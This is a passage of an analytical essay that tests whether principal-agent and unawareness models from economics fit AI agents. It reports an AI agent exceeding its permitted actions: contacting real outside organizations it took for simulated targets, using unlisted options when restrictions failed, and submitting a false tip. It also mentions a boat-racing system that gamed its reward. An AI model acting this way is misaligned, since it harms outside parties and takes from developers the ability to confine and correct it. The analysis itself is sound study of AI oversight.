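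Developers can also test some of the theory's predictions without naming a missing action. If the reasoning about high-cost types carries over to AI systems, a coding agent should report permissions it lacks far more often than permissions it doesn't need. A developer could count both kinds of report in its logs. Roughly equal counts would suggest that the theory doesn't carry over well.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

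Only someone who already knows about outside contact can draw the lattice for the coding example. Anyone can draw it after the incidents of 2026, but the developer who needed it could not have. The models are therefore better at explaining a gap after the event than at finding one beforehand. Drawing the lattice afterwards also makes the missing possibility seem as if it had been obvious. An auditor who has read incident reports from several companies can apply the models to a developer who has not, but the auditor's lattice may have gaps too.

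The disclosure models also require an agent that knows what the principal has missed. Claude did not know this in the July incidents. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it believed the three organizations were simulated targets, as its instructions implied. The mistake was not entirely innocent, since Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Still, a reward for telling the developer about outside contact would achieve little if the system believed it was only contacting simulated targets.

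An AI system may find an option without having a concept of it. The boat-racing system learned to circle its targets because that scored well, and it could have done so without any concept of a race. In games with unawareness, players can choose only actions they are aware of. A modeler could instead treat the system's discovery as a chance event, but then no party has anything to reveal. Language models are harder to classify. They can often describe what they did, but the description may have nothing to do with how they came to do it.

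"The developer" is also usually several people. One engineer may know that the test machine has an internet connection, while another knows that the agent will invent its own tasks. Neither has thought of the agent writing to a stranger, though someone who knew both facts might. In a model with a single principal, one person would know both facts and be assumed to have thought of every combination of them.

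Auster and Pavoni's delegation model also assumes that the agent stays within the permitted list. Carlier and Davidson raised this problem with delegation research in general, which assumes that the principal can confine the agent. In most of Anthropic's October cases, a restriction did not hold. It matters less which options such an agent reveals, because it may use the unlisted ones anyway.

AI systems don't earn wages, but Carlier and Davidson think this makes little difference, since an economic model could replace the wage with something else the system wants, such as computing power. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, are less confident. They write that a principal would have to understand what "motivates" an agent, or assume that it responds as people do, to realign its incentives. They also report that a language model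 may behave differently when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, which is a problem if the model is a party to a contract. Kolt also doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well for agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret.

But unlike an employer, a developer can change the agent. Anthropic responded to the October cases by modifying its training to make such behavior less likely. A system that reliably stopped when it could not finish a task as given would avoid many unlisted harms, even if its instructions were no more complete. Unawareness models are of little help in analyzing this remedy because they treat the agent's preferences as fixed.

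### Contracts designed for AI agents

Recent work on contracts for AI agents still mostly assumes that both sides have the same list of possibilities. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most by letting the agent have false beliefs about how likely each action is to lead to each state. The principal and agent act in a Markov decision process, and at each step the principal offers payments that depend on what happens next. However, they still share one set of states and one set of actions.

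In simulations with five states, three actions and three steps, the principal had to promise higher payments than when it and the agent both had correct beliefs. The principal still did better, because the agent overestimated its chances of reaching the high-paying states and the principal paid it less than it had expected.

Here the principal knows the truth, which reverses the roles in the coding example. The principal starts with a finite list of candidate models of the agent and uses Bayes' rule to learn which is right. If the agent's actual beliefs are not on the list, no amount of evidence can add them. A developer whose candidates are "careful with records" and "careless with records" could learn a lot from a hundred tests and still never arrive at "writes to strangers".

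Gabison and Xian discuss tasks that a principal has specified incompletely. They say this happens because anticipating every scenario would take an impossible amount of work, which is only one of the five explanations. It may not be the right one for the false tip in Philadelphia, since a ban on submitting forms would have taken only one sentence.
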